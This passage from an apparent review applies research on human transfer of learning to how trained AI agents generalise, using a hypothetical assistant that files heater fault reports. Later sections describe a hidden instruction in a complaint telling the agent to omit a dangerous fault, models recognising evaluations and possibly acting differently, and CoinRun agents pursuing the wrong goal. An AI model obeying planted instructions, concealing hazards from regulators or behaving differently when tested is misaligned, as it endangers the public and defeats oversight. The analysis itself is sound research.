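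The advantage also disappeared after students spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire. Those who had compared the stories then did no better before the hint than people who had read no story. In further experiments, Catrambone and Holyoak obtained more unprompted solutions, even after a week, by using three stories, asking detailed questions about them, and rewording the radiation problem to bring out a feature it shared with the stories. The rewording helped students with the new problem without affecting how well they had learned the principle.

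In 1983, Gick and Holyoak found that adding a statement of the principle to a single story did little to help students solve the radiation problem unprompted. This is a problem for the simplest form of the view, because telling people a principle is evidently not enough to make them use it. However, Catrambone and Holyoak cite studies in statistics and algebra in which people who learned abstract rules together with examples often applied them without a hint. Learning rules and examples together may matter more than learning either alone.

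### What makes an old case come to mind

Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, varied surface and structural similarity separately. Their students read about a physics laboratory that had to repair the filament inside a sealed light bulb by aiming several weak beams at it. The beams were either lasers, which resemble X-rays, or ultrasound, which resembles them less. This was a surface difference because it didn't affect why the solution worked. The structural difference was the reason for using weak beams. In some versions, a strong beam would have broken the glass, just as strong rays would destroy healthy tissue, while in others no single machine was strong enough.

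The students, 15 or 16 in each group, then tried the radiation problem.

| Version of the story | Solved before a hint | Solved in total, with a hint if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Laser, fragile glass | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% |
| Laser, weak machines | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, weak machines | 13% | 47% |

Before the hint, both kinds of similarity mattered about equally. Afterwards, the choice of beam made almost no difference (68 per cent for laser and 64 for ultrasound), but the reason for using weak beams still mattered (78 per cent for fragile glass and 54 for weak machines). A measure of surface distance can therefore help predict whether people will notice a connection, but be of little use in predicting whether they could use it. Holyoak and Koh warn that they tested a narrow range of material, and that greater surface differences might also make the old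 case harder to apply.

Students can also transfer a solution to a closely similar problem after a delay. In another of their experiments, 21 students had read the radiation problem and its solution in a psychology textbook several days earlier. When they were given the light-bulb problem with no hint, 81 per cent solved it, compared with 10 per cent of students who had used other textbooks.

Dedre Gentner's theory of *structure-mapping*, published in 1983, explains how people apply an old case once they have it in mind. Gentner distinguishes attributes, which describe one object (the fortress is large), from relations, which link two or more (the army attacks the fortress). Some relations link other relations, as when one event causes or prevents another. To draw an analogy, people pair the objects in the two situations so that the relations match, even if the objects look nothing alike.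 The army corresponds to the rays and the fortress to the tumour. People prefer pairings that preserve a connected system of causes over those that preserve isolated similarities. They can then use the old case to fill in what is missing from the new one. The general divided the army because a large force could not use one road, so the doctor should divide the rays.

Whether the two cases match depends on how abstractly a person describes them. Gick and Holyoak point out that the mines threaten the army, but the rays threaten the healthy tissue, so the army and the rays play different roles at this level. They match if the person describes both cases as ruling out a full-strength approach along a single path. But a description can also be too abstract to help. One student who failed to solve the problem wrote only that the story "showed a unique way to attack a problem".

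Holyoak and Koh disagree with Gentner about what counts as structure. They count a feature as structural if it affects success, whatever its logical form. The fragility of the glass is an attribute of one object, but it is structural because it is the reason for using weak beams. The danger of a heater fault could count as structural in the same way, because it is the reason to report the fault.

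Structure-mapping helps explain why people can be good at using analogies but bad at thinking of them. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving inert knowledge*, note that people usually apply an earlier case well once they recall it, but often fail to recall it in a new context. They argue that identifying what cases have in common makes recall more likely. This can also help when done later, as the new problem arises. Kurtz and Loewenstein found in *Converging on a new role for analogy in problem solving and retrieval* that people who compared two unsolved problems were better at recalling a relevant story they had read earlier.

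Experts may need less help recalling useful cases from other fields. In 1981, Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked people to sort physics problems into groups. Beginners tended to group the problems by the objects in them, such as slopes or springs, while experts grouped them by the principle needed to solve them, such as conservation of energy. Holyoak and Koh infer that experts should be better at recalling useful cases, because they attend to the features that matter.

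That inference goes beyond the sorting experiment, because the experts in it had also solved far more problems than the novices. Perkins and Salomon describe research on chess, physics and medical diagnosis in which expert performance depended on a large store of specialised knowledge. People may be able to see a principle in an unfamiliar case because they have met it in many familiar ones.

### The low road and the high road

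Perkins and Salomon try to reconcile the findings by proposing that transfer happens in two ways. In *low-road* transfer, a new situation resembles an old one closely enough to trigger a well-practised response. A car driver who rents a truck can steer it without thinking. In *high-road* transfer, a person deliberately works out the general pattern in a situation and searches for other cases that fit it. For example, someone might see that arteries and power lines both branch because they have to deliver something to every part of a region.

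Low-road transfer requires a lot of varied practice. Perkins and Salomon illustrate this with two studies of literacy. Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai people of West Africa, who have their own script but used it for only a few purposes. Those who could read it did no better on general tests of thinking than those who could not. Alexander Luria had earlier found large effects of literacy and education in the Soviet Union, where people used reading and writing in many ways. But Luria's literate participants had also been to school, so the variety of uses may not explain the whole difference.

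High-road transfer takes time and effort, and a person needs a reason to attempt it. One way to encourage it is to teach people to monitor their own thinking. Perkins and Salomon cite a review of attempts to teach memory strategies to children with intellectual disabilities. Many produced no transfer to slightly different tasks. The successful ones had also taught the children to monitor their thinking, which may have helped them recognise when to use a strategy.

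If Perkins and Salomon are right, distance should affect the two kinds of transfer differently. Low-road transfer mostly happens in situations that look like training, so surface similarity should predict fairly well where it works. High-road transfer can happen in situations that look nothing like training, as long as they share a principle with it and the learner searches for that principle. Calling a situation "far" would then mean that habit is unlikely to be enough there, without implying that transfer will fail.

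### Transfer that shows up as faster learning

In 1999, John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz argued that psychologists had been testing for transfer in the wrong way. Most experiments give people one attempt at a new problem, with no books, feedback or chance to revise. Bransford and Schwartz called this "sequestered problem solving". They thought researchers should also measure *preparation for future learning*, or how well earlier learning equips people to learn something new.

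*Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* (Schwartz, Bransford and Sears, 2005) illustrates the argument with a study by Kay Burgess. She asked ten- and eleven-year-olds and college students to plan how to increase the number of bald eagles in their state. Both groups' plans were unworkable. But when she asked what they would need to find out, the children asked about the eagles themselves, such as what they eat, while the college students asked what had caused the decline and what kinds of ecosystem eagles need. The planning task, a one-shot test, had not revealed this difference, which could affect what they learned next.

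A sceptic can reply that Burgess did not test whether the better questions led to better learning. The students were also much older, so their questions need not have come from anything specific they had studied. The National Research Council describes a stronger experiment by Schwartz and colleagues, in which college students learned about memory. One group compared simplified data from experiments and then heard a lecture. A second read and summarised a text before the same lecture, and a third spent twice as long on the data but heard no lecture. The group that had both the data and the lecture was much better than the others at predicting the results of a new experiment. Working with the data had made the lecture more useful, and a test given before the lecture might have missed that benefit.

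Sceptics can better answer that faster later learning does not show that people have understood a principle. Singley and Anderson measured this faster learning in users of text editors and predicted it from the number of shared rules. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that researchers on skill learning had long used such measures, and that earlier learning in those studies often hurt performance at first and helped only after some practice. Detterman defines transfer as the extent to which a behaviour is repeated in a new situation, which would exclude much of what Schwartz and colleagues want to count. The dispute is partly over words, but the right measure depends on which result people need. A school can reasonably be pleased if its pupils learn faster in their next job, but a pilot needs to respond correctly to an engine fire the first time.

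Judd's experiment and its successor are closer to tests of future learning than is usually assumed, because the boys kept shooting and could see where they had missed. Neither experiment showed that understanding refraction would make the first shot at a new depth accurate.

### What the view predicts for trained agents

For AI agents, the view implies that training on the reasons for good conduct should lead them to follow the trainers' intent in a wider range of situations than training on examples alone. Suppose the heater firm adds an explanation to its chat transcripts that people cannot protect themselves from a danger they don't know about, so anyone in a position to prevent harm should be told. This reason also applies to reports to the regulator.

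The assistant still has to notice that the reason applies. If it treats the report as a form to fill in, its training on customers' safety may not affect what it writes. To test this, the firm could run the same job with and without a line saying that what the assistant learned about helping customers may be relevant. If the report mentions the thermostat only when that line is included, the assistant probably failed to notice the connection without it. An instruction to list every known fault would be a worse test, because it would also tell the assistant what to include.

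Results like Holyoak and Koh's would suggest that changes in wording or document format mainly affect whether an assistant notices that the explanation applies, so a general reminder should remove most of their effect. A change that bears on the reason should still matter after the reminder. For instance, an assistant might find it harder to apply the explanation to a fault that endangers no one now but will as the heater ages.

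The human evidence also suggests that a single example with a principle attached would probably do little to teach the reasons. Several examples from different settings, with an explanation of what they have in common, should work better. Researchers have begun to test whether training models on reasons has a similar advantage.

Understanding should also make an agent more selective. An assistant that understands why faults matter should report the thermostat prominently, not in the middle of a list of complaints about scratched paint, and it should leave out a customer's medical history if the regulator doesn't need it. If an assistant trained on reasons disclosed everything to everyone, it would have learned a broader habit without much understanding of the purpose.

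In the experiments on people, however, the learners already shared the experimenters' goal. The boys wanted to hit the target and the students wanted to solve the doctor's problem, so understanding helped them do what they were already trying to do. In the filing job, the reason has to affect what the agent tries to do, perhaps against the firm's wish to avoid a recall. An agent could correctly explain why a regulator needs to know about the thermostat and still leave it out. If agents trained on reasons left it out even after a reminder, and were no more honest than agents trained on the same number of examples, the view would have failed as a guide to conduct, even if it described problem-solving well.

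## The view that distance has several dimensions, tested on AI distribution shifts

Psychologists who sided with Thorndike or with Judd mostly argued about how far learning transfers. Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci thought the argument had stalled because researchers had not specified in what respect a new situation was far from the old one. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), they replaced the single scale from near to far with nine dimensions and sorted existing experiments along them. Studies that seemed to contradict each other had often tested different kinds of transfer.

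### The nine dimensions

Three of the dimensions concern content (what a person carries over). The other six concern context (when and where the person learns it and later uses it). The table gives the two ends of each dimension and a point in between.

| Dimension | One end | Between | Other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | A procedure | A way of representing a problem | A principle or rule of thumb |
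| Performance change | Speed | Accuracy | Choice of approach |
| Memory demands | Carry out a given method | Recognise that a method fits, then use it | Recall a method, recognise that it fits, then use it |
| Knowledge domain | Mice to rats | Biology to economics | Science to art |
| Physical context | Same schoolroom | School to research laboratory | School to beach |
| Temporal context | Same session | Weeks later | Years later |
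| Functional context | Both academic | Schoolwork to tax forms | Schoolwork to play |
| Social context | Alone both times | Alone, then in a small group | Alone, then in society at large |
| Modality | Written, same format | Book to oral exam | Lecture to wood carving |

Performance change is the kind of improvement a researcher looks for in the new task, such as greater speed, greater accuracy or a better approach. A test of speed could miss a better approach. Memory demands depend on how much help the test gives. By this measure, Gick and Holyoak's students who had a hint took a different test from those who didn't, even though they all worked on the same radiation problem.

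The content dimensions also suggest when transfer should be easiest. According to *Brief Strategy Training in Aging*, Barnett and Ceci expected it to be most likely when people apply a general principle to a specific task, when the two tasks have similar requirements, and when the new task demands little of memory. The training in that study met these conditions by teaching people how memory works and having them practise matching names to faces. Afterwards they were also better at recalling names paired with occupations, while a control group did not improve. The study counts this as near transfer because scores on the occupation task correlated more strongly with scores on the trained task than scores on the other transfer tasks did. This correlation also measures distance, but it is based on people's performance rather than a description of the tasks.

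An experiment by Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett (1986) shows why labelling transfer simply "near" or "far" can be unhelpful. They phoned statistics students at home for what seemed to be an opinion survey about sport. One question asked why the best newcomer of a baseball season usually does less well the following year. Students at the end of their course were more likely than those at the start to give a statistical answer, such as that an exceptional season is partly luck. The survey was far from the course in subject, place and purpose, and somewhat far in modality, since the students answered aloud. But each student worked alone both times, and little time had passed since the course. The result is good evidence of transfer across subjects and settings, but not of transfer across years.

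### The case against a single effect size

Barnett and Ceci think it is misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer, because that compares "apples and oranges". Suppose a course improves test scores by 0.5 standard deviations when only the subject changes, but has no effect when a year has also passed. A review of eight studies of the first kind and two of the second would report an average of 0.4. A review of two of the first kind and eight of the second would report 0.1. The averages would differ only because researchers had chosen to run different studies, and neither would match the result of any study.

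The second-order meta-analysis by Sala and colleagues compared cognitive training programmes, such as chess and music, but not the effects of changing the place, the delay or the purpose. It found no more variation between kinds of training than chance would produce. This seems to count against the view that distance has several dimensions, because one number can summarise all the programmes if every effect is near zero. But an average of zero for brain training is compatible with substantial transfer from a statistics course to a phone survey.

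Barnett and Ceci concluded that there is substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, and that researchers had not tested the conditions critical to many important questions. Their scheme has too many combinations for any programme of experiments to cover. Three steps on each of the three content dimensions and five on each of the six context dimensions give 3³ × 5⁶ = 421,875 combinations, and even two values per dimension give 512. Anyone using the scheme to predict an untested case therefore has to assume something about how the dimensions combine.

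### Problems in applying the taxonomy

The taxonomy provides a profile of nine values, but no rule for combining them into a single distance. One could use a weighted sum, d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₉d₉, where dᵢ is the distance on dimension i and wᵢ is its weight. Without weights, a move from biology to art counts no more than a move from a schoolroom to a beach. Someone would have to estimate the weights from results, and different skills might need different ones. A sum also assumes that the dimensions act independently, but a year's delay may do little harm to a skill used in its original setting and much more if the setting has also changed.

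Dinsmore, Baggetta and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of Initial Learning, Problem Features, Prior Knowledge, and Pattern Recognition*, complain that taxonomies typically consider only one dimension at a time. This is a fairer criticism of how researchers use Barnett and Ceci's taxonomy than of the taxonomy itself, which places each study on several dimensions at once. Dinsmore and colleagues tested a four-cell grid that divides tasks by whether they are in the same subject or a different one, and by whether they share surface features or only structure. For example, someone might learn to multiply probabilities from a problem about guessing answers on a mathematics test, then have to estimate the joint likelihood of conditions for alien life.

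Their study of 178 people in the United States and New Zealand found that the type of problem predicted successful transfer. Prior knowledge predicted success only on problems whose structural features differed, so its effect depended on the kind of change, which a list of separate dimensions would not show. Nearly 11 per cent of participants could not solve the original problem after studying it. Their failure on a later problem would not be evidence about distance, because they had no solution to transfer.

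Raters can also disagree about where a case falls on each dimension. *Transfer*, the review for biology teachers, describes a student who learns genetics in class and then discusses the likely eye colour of a relative's baby during the winter break. It rates the change as near in subject, time and social context, and far in physical setting and modality. But on Barnett and Ceci's scale, a delay of a few weeks is halfway to the far end, and moving from individual work to a conversation is at least one step from the near end.

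Two other judgements in the review are harder to reconcile with the scale. It describes applying knowledge of bats' wings to aircraft as relatively near transfer in subject, and moving between two ideas in the same section of a chapter on evolution as much farther. By school subject, the two ideas about evolution would be nearer. The review seems to judge subject distance by whether the same principle applies. That may be more useful for a teacher, but it makes structural similarity part of a dimension that was supposed to describe the field of knowledge.

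*Context* is also ambiguous. *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning* points out that memory researchers often use it to mean a physical place, such as on land or under water. Motor skills researchers usually mean the constraints of the task and the training setting, and educational researchers often mean the similarity of the materials or mental operations. Researchers from these fields could therefore all report transfer to "a new context" after changing quite different things.

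Distance also depends on who judges it. *Learner Perceived Similarity and Transfer*, by Kaminske, describes two experiments by David Menendez (2026) in which people watched a short video about ladybird metamorphosis and also arranged pictures of animals by similarity. Menendez had classed other insects as transfer cases and non-insects as cases of *overextension*, where applying the lesson would be a mistake. The learners' arrangements broadly matched this classification, but they often grouped animals by habitat or appearance, such as putting snakes with worms. The learners' own similarity judgements, some of which an expert taxonomy would have missed, consistently predicted transfer.

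Overextension is a further problem for the scheme, which describes how far apart two situations are but not whether the learning *should* carry over. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) discusses experts who move between fields that share vocabulary and professional settings but differ in causal mechanisms. The new field feels near, so they apply their usual reasoning when they should not. The heater firm's assistant could make the same mistake with a battery-powered heater. The customer's complaint might read the same as one about a mains heater, but "unplug it" would not stop a damaged battery from catching fire.

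Users of the taxonomy often simplify it. *A Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of educational applications of cognitive psychology, lists only the six context dimensions. In AI, *Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)* (Doleh and Chinnam, 2026) cites Barnett and Ceci as a basis for testing how models transfer knowledge, but proposes to measure accuracy along a single gradient from near to far, which the taxonomy was meant to replace. The MAAC framework is so far theoretical.

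Researchers could measure how consistently people apply the nine dimensions by having two raters classify the same cases independently. They could then calculate Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, as κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the proportion of cases on which the raters agree and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. If each rater calls half the cases near and half far, they will agree on about 50 per cent by chance, so agreement on 89 per cent would give a kappa of 0.78. Doleh and Chinnam obtained that kappa when two people categorised the literature for their review. A similar exercise with AI deployments would show whether developers can use the taxonomy reliably, before anyone tests whether it predicts behaviour.

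### How machine-learning researchers define a shift

Machine-learning researchers describe distribution shift in terms of probabilities. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls the setting in which a model is trained the *source domain* and the setting in which it is evaluated the *target domain*. Classical guarantees that a model will perform as well on new data as in training assume that both domains have the same distribution, so they do not apply under distribution shift.

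Let x be an input, such as a customer's complaint, and y the correct answer, such as "dangerous" or "harmless". The joint distribution factors in two ways: p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y). The source distribution is p₀ and the target distribution is p₁. Researchers commonly distinguish three kinds of shift by which factor changes between them.

- In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input does not: p₀(x) ≠ p₁(x), while p₀(y | x) = p₁(y | x). In winter, for example, the firm receives more complaints about heaters that will not switch off.
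- In *label shift*, the answers become more or less common, but inputs with a given answer look the same as before: p₀(y) ≠ p₁(y), while p₀(x | y) = p₁(x | y). A bad batch of thermostats might make dangerous faults more frequent without changing how customers describe them.
- In *concept shift*, the correct answer for the same input changes: p₀(y | x) ≠ p₁(y | x). For example, a regulator might decide that a discoloured plug, previously harmless, now counts as dangerous.

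The categories overlap. Suppose that half of all complaints about dangerous faults mention a burning smell, compared with 5 per cent of complaints about harmless ones. If 2 per cent of faults are dangerous, a complaint that mentions the smell has a 17 per cent chance of being about a dangerous fault (0.01/0.059). If a bad batch raises the share of dangerous faults to 20 per cent, the chance rises to 71 per cent (0.10/0.14). This is label shift, but it also meets the formal definition of concept shift because p(y | x) has changed. To choose between the two categories, the analyst needs to know what caused the change.

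*Adapting, Fast and Slow* notes that researchers have often used the divergence between source and target inputs to estimate how related two domains are. One simple measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If the mix of complaints goes from 80 per cent about heaters and 20 per cent about kettles to half about each, the distance is 0.3. But if the complaints stay the same and the regulator changes its rules, the distance is zero, even if many of the old answers are now wrong.

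The three formulas also leave the analyst to decide what x includes. In the filing job, the agent reads the same complaint about a thermostat that it might have seen in a chat. If x is only the complaint, the correct response has changed from advice to unplug the heater to an entry in a safety report, which is concept shift. If x also includes the instruction and the intended reader, the input is new and the standard of honesty need not have changed, which is covariate shift. Both descriptions are valid. The formulas are precise once x and y are specified, but for an agent, most of the analyst's effort goes into specifying them.

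### Graded levels, checklists and benchmarks

In 2005, the American defence research agency DARPA launched a Transfer Learning programme with a scale of ten levels of transfer above memorisation. The early levels are easiest to see in physics problems, which Matthew Klenk and Kenneth Forbus later used to test a system that reasoned by analogy. For example, the system might learn to calculate where a thrown ball will hit a wall.

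| Level | New problem |
|---|---|
| 1. Parameterising | The ball is slightly faster |
| 2. Extrapolating | The ball is so slow that it lands before reaching the wall |
| 3. Restructuring | The problem gives the height of impact and asks for the speed |
| 4. Extending | The problem includes extra details that do not matter |
| 5. Restyling | A stone flies towards a cliff |
| 6. Composing | The ball first rolls down a ramp, which requires a method from another problem |

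The remaining levels, called abstracting, generalising, reformulating and differing, involve larger changes in how the system has to represent the problem. The scale describes tasks more specifically than "near" and "far" do, but it assumes that the changes can be ranked by distance. Replacing a ball with a stone may not take a system farther than asking it to work backwards from the answer. A single problem can also combine several of these changes. In the filing job, the agent has to ignore irrelevant complaints in the report and combine diagnosis with form-filling. Graded scales are still in use, including a five-level one by Zhang and colleagues for programming problems.

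*A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues, 2023) classifies more than 700 experiments in natural language processing (NLP), the field that includes language models. It uses five axes: why the researchers ran the test, what type of generalisation they were testing, how the data shifted, where the shifted data came from, and between which stages of a model's development the shift occurred. The types of generalisation include transfer to a new task, subject or language, and combining familiar parts in new ways.

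The last axis covers a case that Barnett and Ceci's scheme leaves open, in which a job is new relative to fine-tuning but familiar from pre-training. A developer can use it to record that the shift from chat to filing is between fine-tuning and use, without calling the job simply near or far. But most of the axes describe the experiment more than the distance, so two developers could agree on every entry and still not know which of two jobs was closer to training.

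The field's terminology is not settled either. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in p(y | x), which other researchers call concept shift, and "full shift" for a change in both p(x) and p(y | x). A developer who reads only the names of the shifts could therefore confuse a change in how common dangerous faults are with a change in what counts as dangerous.

Jensen Gao and colleagues proposed a taxonomy for robots that is easier to apply in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Policies* (2025). They start from a specific task and ask whether a change affects what the robot sees, the instruction it receives, or the movements it must make. They call these visual, semantic and behavioural generalisation. If the task is to put a carrot on a plate, a new tablecloth is a visual change and "put the orange vegetable on the plate" is a semantic one. Moving the carrot is both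 visual and behavioural, because the robot sees a different scene and must reach somewhere else.

Two raters could check most of these classifications by looking at the robot's inputs and the movements required. The same approach would work fairly well for the heater firm, where the complaints database looks different from a chat, the instruction is new, and the agent must take different actions. But the taxonomy has no separate category for a change in whose interests the agent serves. Such a change rarely arises when a robot puts a carrot on a plate, so there is little reason to include it in a taxonomy built around such tasks.

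The GENIES benchmark comes closer to testing how intent generalises. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied reward models, which judge a language model's responses and can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. Each reward model had to choose which of two responses followed an instruction better. The researchers trained it on one set of examples and tested it on another, using 69 pairs of training and test sets in eight categories. Six of the categories contain "extreme" shifts, such as a change of skill or a move from poor responses to better ones. Other shifts "probe" for a particular failure, such as preferring responses that flatter the user.

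Distance in subject matter was a poor guide to how hard a test was. A reward model based on Meta's LLaMA-30B, trained to judge answers to Python programming instructions, chose correctly on 84 per cent of questions about American history, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Yet reward models often failed on simple instructions that included an offer of $100 for breaking a rule, such as one against answering in capitals. Clymer and colleagues found that the models tended to prefer text like that on the internet, where a person might well take the money. In programming and history, the response most like internet text was usually also the one that followed the instructions.

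GENIES also distinguishes between a model that lacks an ability and one that has it but fails to use it. Let S be a model's accuracy on the new examples after training on the old ones, and T its accuracy after training on a sample of the new type. *Elicitation* is S/T. If S is 72 per cent and T is 90 per cent, elicitation is 0.8, so the model gets right about four-fifths of what it seems able to. The estimate is imperfect because training on new examples can teach a model new skills as well as reveal existing ones. Clymer and colleagues built the benchmark from the 15 hardest shifts. On six of them, even methods that used models' internal representations did about as well as chance or worse.

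The models in that benchmark are now old, so its scores do not show how current models would do. It also tested models as judges of text, not as agents. Its division between extreme and probing shifts is still useful because it separates how different a situation looks from whether it exposes a particular mistaken rule.

### Gaps inside the training range and cases beyond it

In *Broadening the training set for alignment*, Seth Herd argues that dividing cases into in- and out-of-distribution is too coarse, because it matters how far outside the training data a case is and in what ways. Herd illustrates this with a network that learns to recognise forks, describing its training data as an island and the cases the data does not cover as water.

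A new fork of a familiar design, seen from familiar angles, is near the edge of the island. If the training set contains forks with three and five tines, a fork with four is in a lake, because there are training examples on both sides of it but none with four. A fork with two or six tines is in a bay, because it is familiar in material, shape and lighting but outside the training range on one dimension that matters. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a glass table, is out at sea. Herd also places a chatbot that has to run the world out at sea.

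The distinction describes where a new case sits among the thousands of situations a trained model has learned from. That position matters, but Barnett and Ceci's dimensions describe only the distance from one learning situation to one new situation. Suppose the firm's transcripts include trivial faults, such as a rattle, and serious ones, such as the sticking thermostat. A cable that becomes dangerous only under a carpet is in a lake, between the two. A fault that would force the firm to recall every heater is in a bay, because the product and the facts are familiar but honesty would cost the firm more than in any transcript.

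Herd suggests different remedies for different gaps. For bays, developers should add borderline cases and think carefully about how the model should treat them. They should also vary details that shouldn't matter, as a vision researcher might train on forks with unusual patterns. This requires knowing which details matter. The firm's name should not affect whether an agent reports a fault, but the country might, because the law differs.

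The picture of an island is open to a mathematical objection because it has two dimensions, while a passage of text or an image may have thousands. Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued in 2021 that in data with more than about 100 dimensions, a new example almost never lies between the training examples in the strict sense of being a weighted average of them. By that definition, nearly every new case is in the sea rather than in a lake. Herd's categories work only when someone has chosen a few relevant dimensions, such as the number of tines or how much an agent loses by being honest. That limits them as a general measure, but it doesn't necessarily make them less useful to a developer choosing what to test.

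### The assistant's new job on nine dimensions

The table below applies Barnett and Ceci's dimensions to the fault-reporting assistant. The near and far examples are possible new jobs for an assistant trained on customer chats, and the fourth column places the filing job between them. A match is good if machine-learning researchers have a category for the same change, and partial if their category covers only some of it.

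| Dimension | Near | Far | Filing job | Matching AI shift | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | Repeat the advice about thermostats | Apply a principle about warning people | Unknown from the transcripts | None: a fact about what the model learned | Absent |
| Performance change | Give the same answers faster | Look for faults unprompted | Far | Change in how testers score the agent | Partial |
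| Memory demands | Report a fault named in the instruction | Find the fault and realise that it must be reported | Far | Covariate shift: the prompt contains fewer cues | Partial |
| Knowledge domain | Another heater | Company accounts | Near | Covariate shift: new subject | Good |
| Physical context | Same chat software | A database and filing tools | Far | Change in environment or tools | Partial |
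| Temporal context | Same week | Three years later | Not specified | Covariate or concept shift over time | Partial |
| Functional context | Help another customer | Meet a legal duty at the firm's expense | Far | Change of task, sometimes concept shift | Partial |
| Social context | One customer | A firm, an official and the public | Middle to far | Change in who instructs or reads, or in the number of agents | Partial |
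| Modality | Chat to email | Chat to spoken warning | Middle | Covariate shift: new format | Good |

Only subject and modality have good matches among AI distribution shifts. Some of the other dimensions, such as time, match only partly. A delay makes transfer harder for people even if nothing else changes, because they forget. A language model with fixed parameters does not forget its training, so temporal distance for a deployed model is mostly a matter of changes in the world. After three years, for example, the firm may sell different heaters under different rules. Further training may also have altered what the model learned.

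Physical context is also an awkward fit, because a language model does not work in a room. Treating its software as the room seems a reasonable analogy, since the tools determine what the agent can see and do. But moving the assistant to the filing system lets it submit an official document, and a pupil does not usually gain a new power to act by changing classrooms.

The lack of a counterpart for learned skill is more serious. Barnett and Ceci's dimension concerns whether a person carries over a procedure or a principle. Categories of distribution shift describe how the data has changed, not what the model learned from the old data. An experimenter can choose whether to teach people a procedure or a principle, although they may not learn what the experimenter intended. The firm can make the same choice when it selects materials, and is equally uncertain what the model will learn.

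The scheme is therefore useful as a checklist. Using it, the firm would notice that filing differs from chat in purpose and in available cues, even though the subject is the same, and a manager would not call the job "near" just because both involve heaters. The scheme is much weaker as a measure of distance. Answering the same customers by phone three years later, using a different software system, is also far on several dimensions, but it gives the agent no new reason to conceal a fault. Without weights, the scheme cannot distinguish that change from the change of purpose in the filing job.

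### Shifts that the human scheme leaves out

Some changes that matter for AI agents do not fit any of the nine dimensions. One is an *adversarial input*, which someone designs to make a particular model fail. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference. An image classifier had labelled the original a panda with 58 per cent confidence, but it labelled the altered version a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. In general, an attacker adds a change δ to the input x, chosen to maximise the model's error while keeping the size of δ below a small limit.

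The altered picture is near the original on every dimension in the taxonomy. People fall for trick questions and confidence tricks, but Barnett and Ceci's scheme doesn't account for an opponent who searches for the learner's weaknesses. For the heater firm, an attack might be a complaint containing a hidden instruction to leave the thermostat out of the report. The subject, format and task would be unchanged, so someone filling in the table would have no reason to mark the case as far.

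An agent's actions can also change which situations it encounters, whereas the standard formulas compare two fixed distributions. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem for imitation training in 2010. Suppose an agent has at most a 1 per cent chance of making its first mistake at each step, and a mistake leads to unfamiliar situations where it gets every remaining step wrong. Over T steps, the expected number of wrong steps is at most 0.01 × T(T + 1)/2. For 20 steps this is 2.1, compared with 0.2 if mistakes had no effect on later steps.

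In the filing job, the assistant might put the thermostat complaints in a folder labelled "minor" at the third step. By the fifteenth step, it is summarising a folder that contains no serious faults. Nothing outside the agent has changed, and someone comparing the two jobs beforehand could not have included that folder in the table. People also create their own circumstances, but the nine dimensions describe the kind of test that experimenters usually set, in which everyone gets the same new problem whatever they did earlier.

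The omission of signs that an agent is being tested is less clear-cut, because Barnett and Ceci's functional context distinguishes a graded exercise from an ungraded one. But a test of an AI agent may be intended to copy its real job exactly, including the stated purpose, and might differ only in a small clue, such as a customer called Jane Test or a database with suspiciously few entries. By 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues had found that leading models could often recognise evaluations. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Recognising a test does not prove that a model will act differently in it. If it does, though, moving from testing to use changes the model's behaviour even though the two settings barely differ on any of the nine dimensions.

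The scheme also has no dimension for whether two rules that gave the same answers throughout training now give different ones. The $100 questions in GENIES were of this kind, and so is the filing job, where honesty and pleasing whoever gives the instructions can require different actions. This could happen even if the report were a chat about the same heater on the same afternoon. To record it, a rater would have to list the rules the assistant might have learned and work out what each would lead it to do. Such a list describes possible goals as much as situations, and it can differ between two agents that had identical scores in training.

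## The view that goals and skills carry over separately

If an agent's goals and skills carry over separately, no single scale from near to far can describe both. An agent might perform badly because a situation is very unlike training, yet have no reason to act against its trainers' wishes. It might also pursue the wrong goal with flawless skill in a situation that looks almost the same as training. This view comes from AI research, and its first experimental support came from a simple video game.

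### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on the game with RL. The layouts varied, so agents could not just memorise a route, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

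Average scores can hide this failure, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) found that a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's small advantage might come entirely from avoiding lava and monsters.

Langosco and colleagues let their agent pass through the end wall to find out what it was pursuing instead of the coin. It reached the wall 114 times and kept running through it every time, so its goal seems to have been to move right, not to reach the wall. The agent's *critic*, the component that estimated how much reward would follow, gave its highest estimates beside the wall, and they didn't clearly change when a coin was present. The critic and the part of the agent that chose its actions had therefore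 learned different substitutes for the coin.

Slightly varying the coin's position during training largely prevented the problem. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels, agents were much more likely to pursue it. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to collect them anywhere. The original agent had become skilful by training on varied layouts, but the coin was always at the end of the level.

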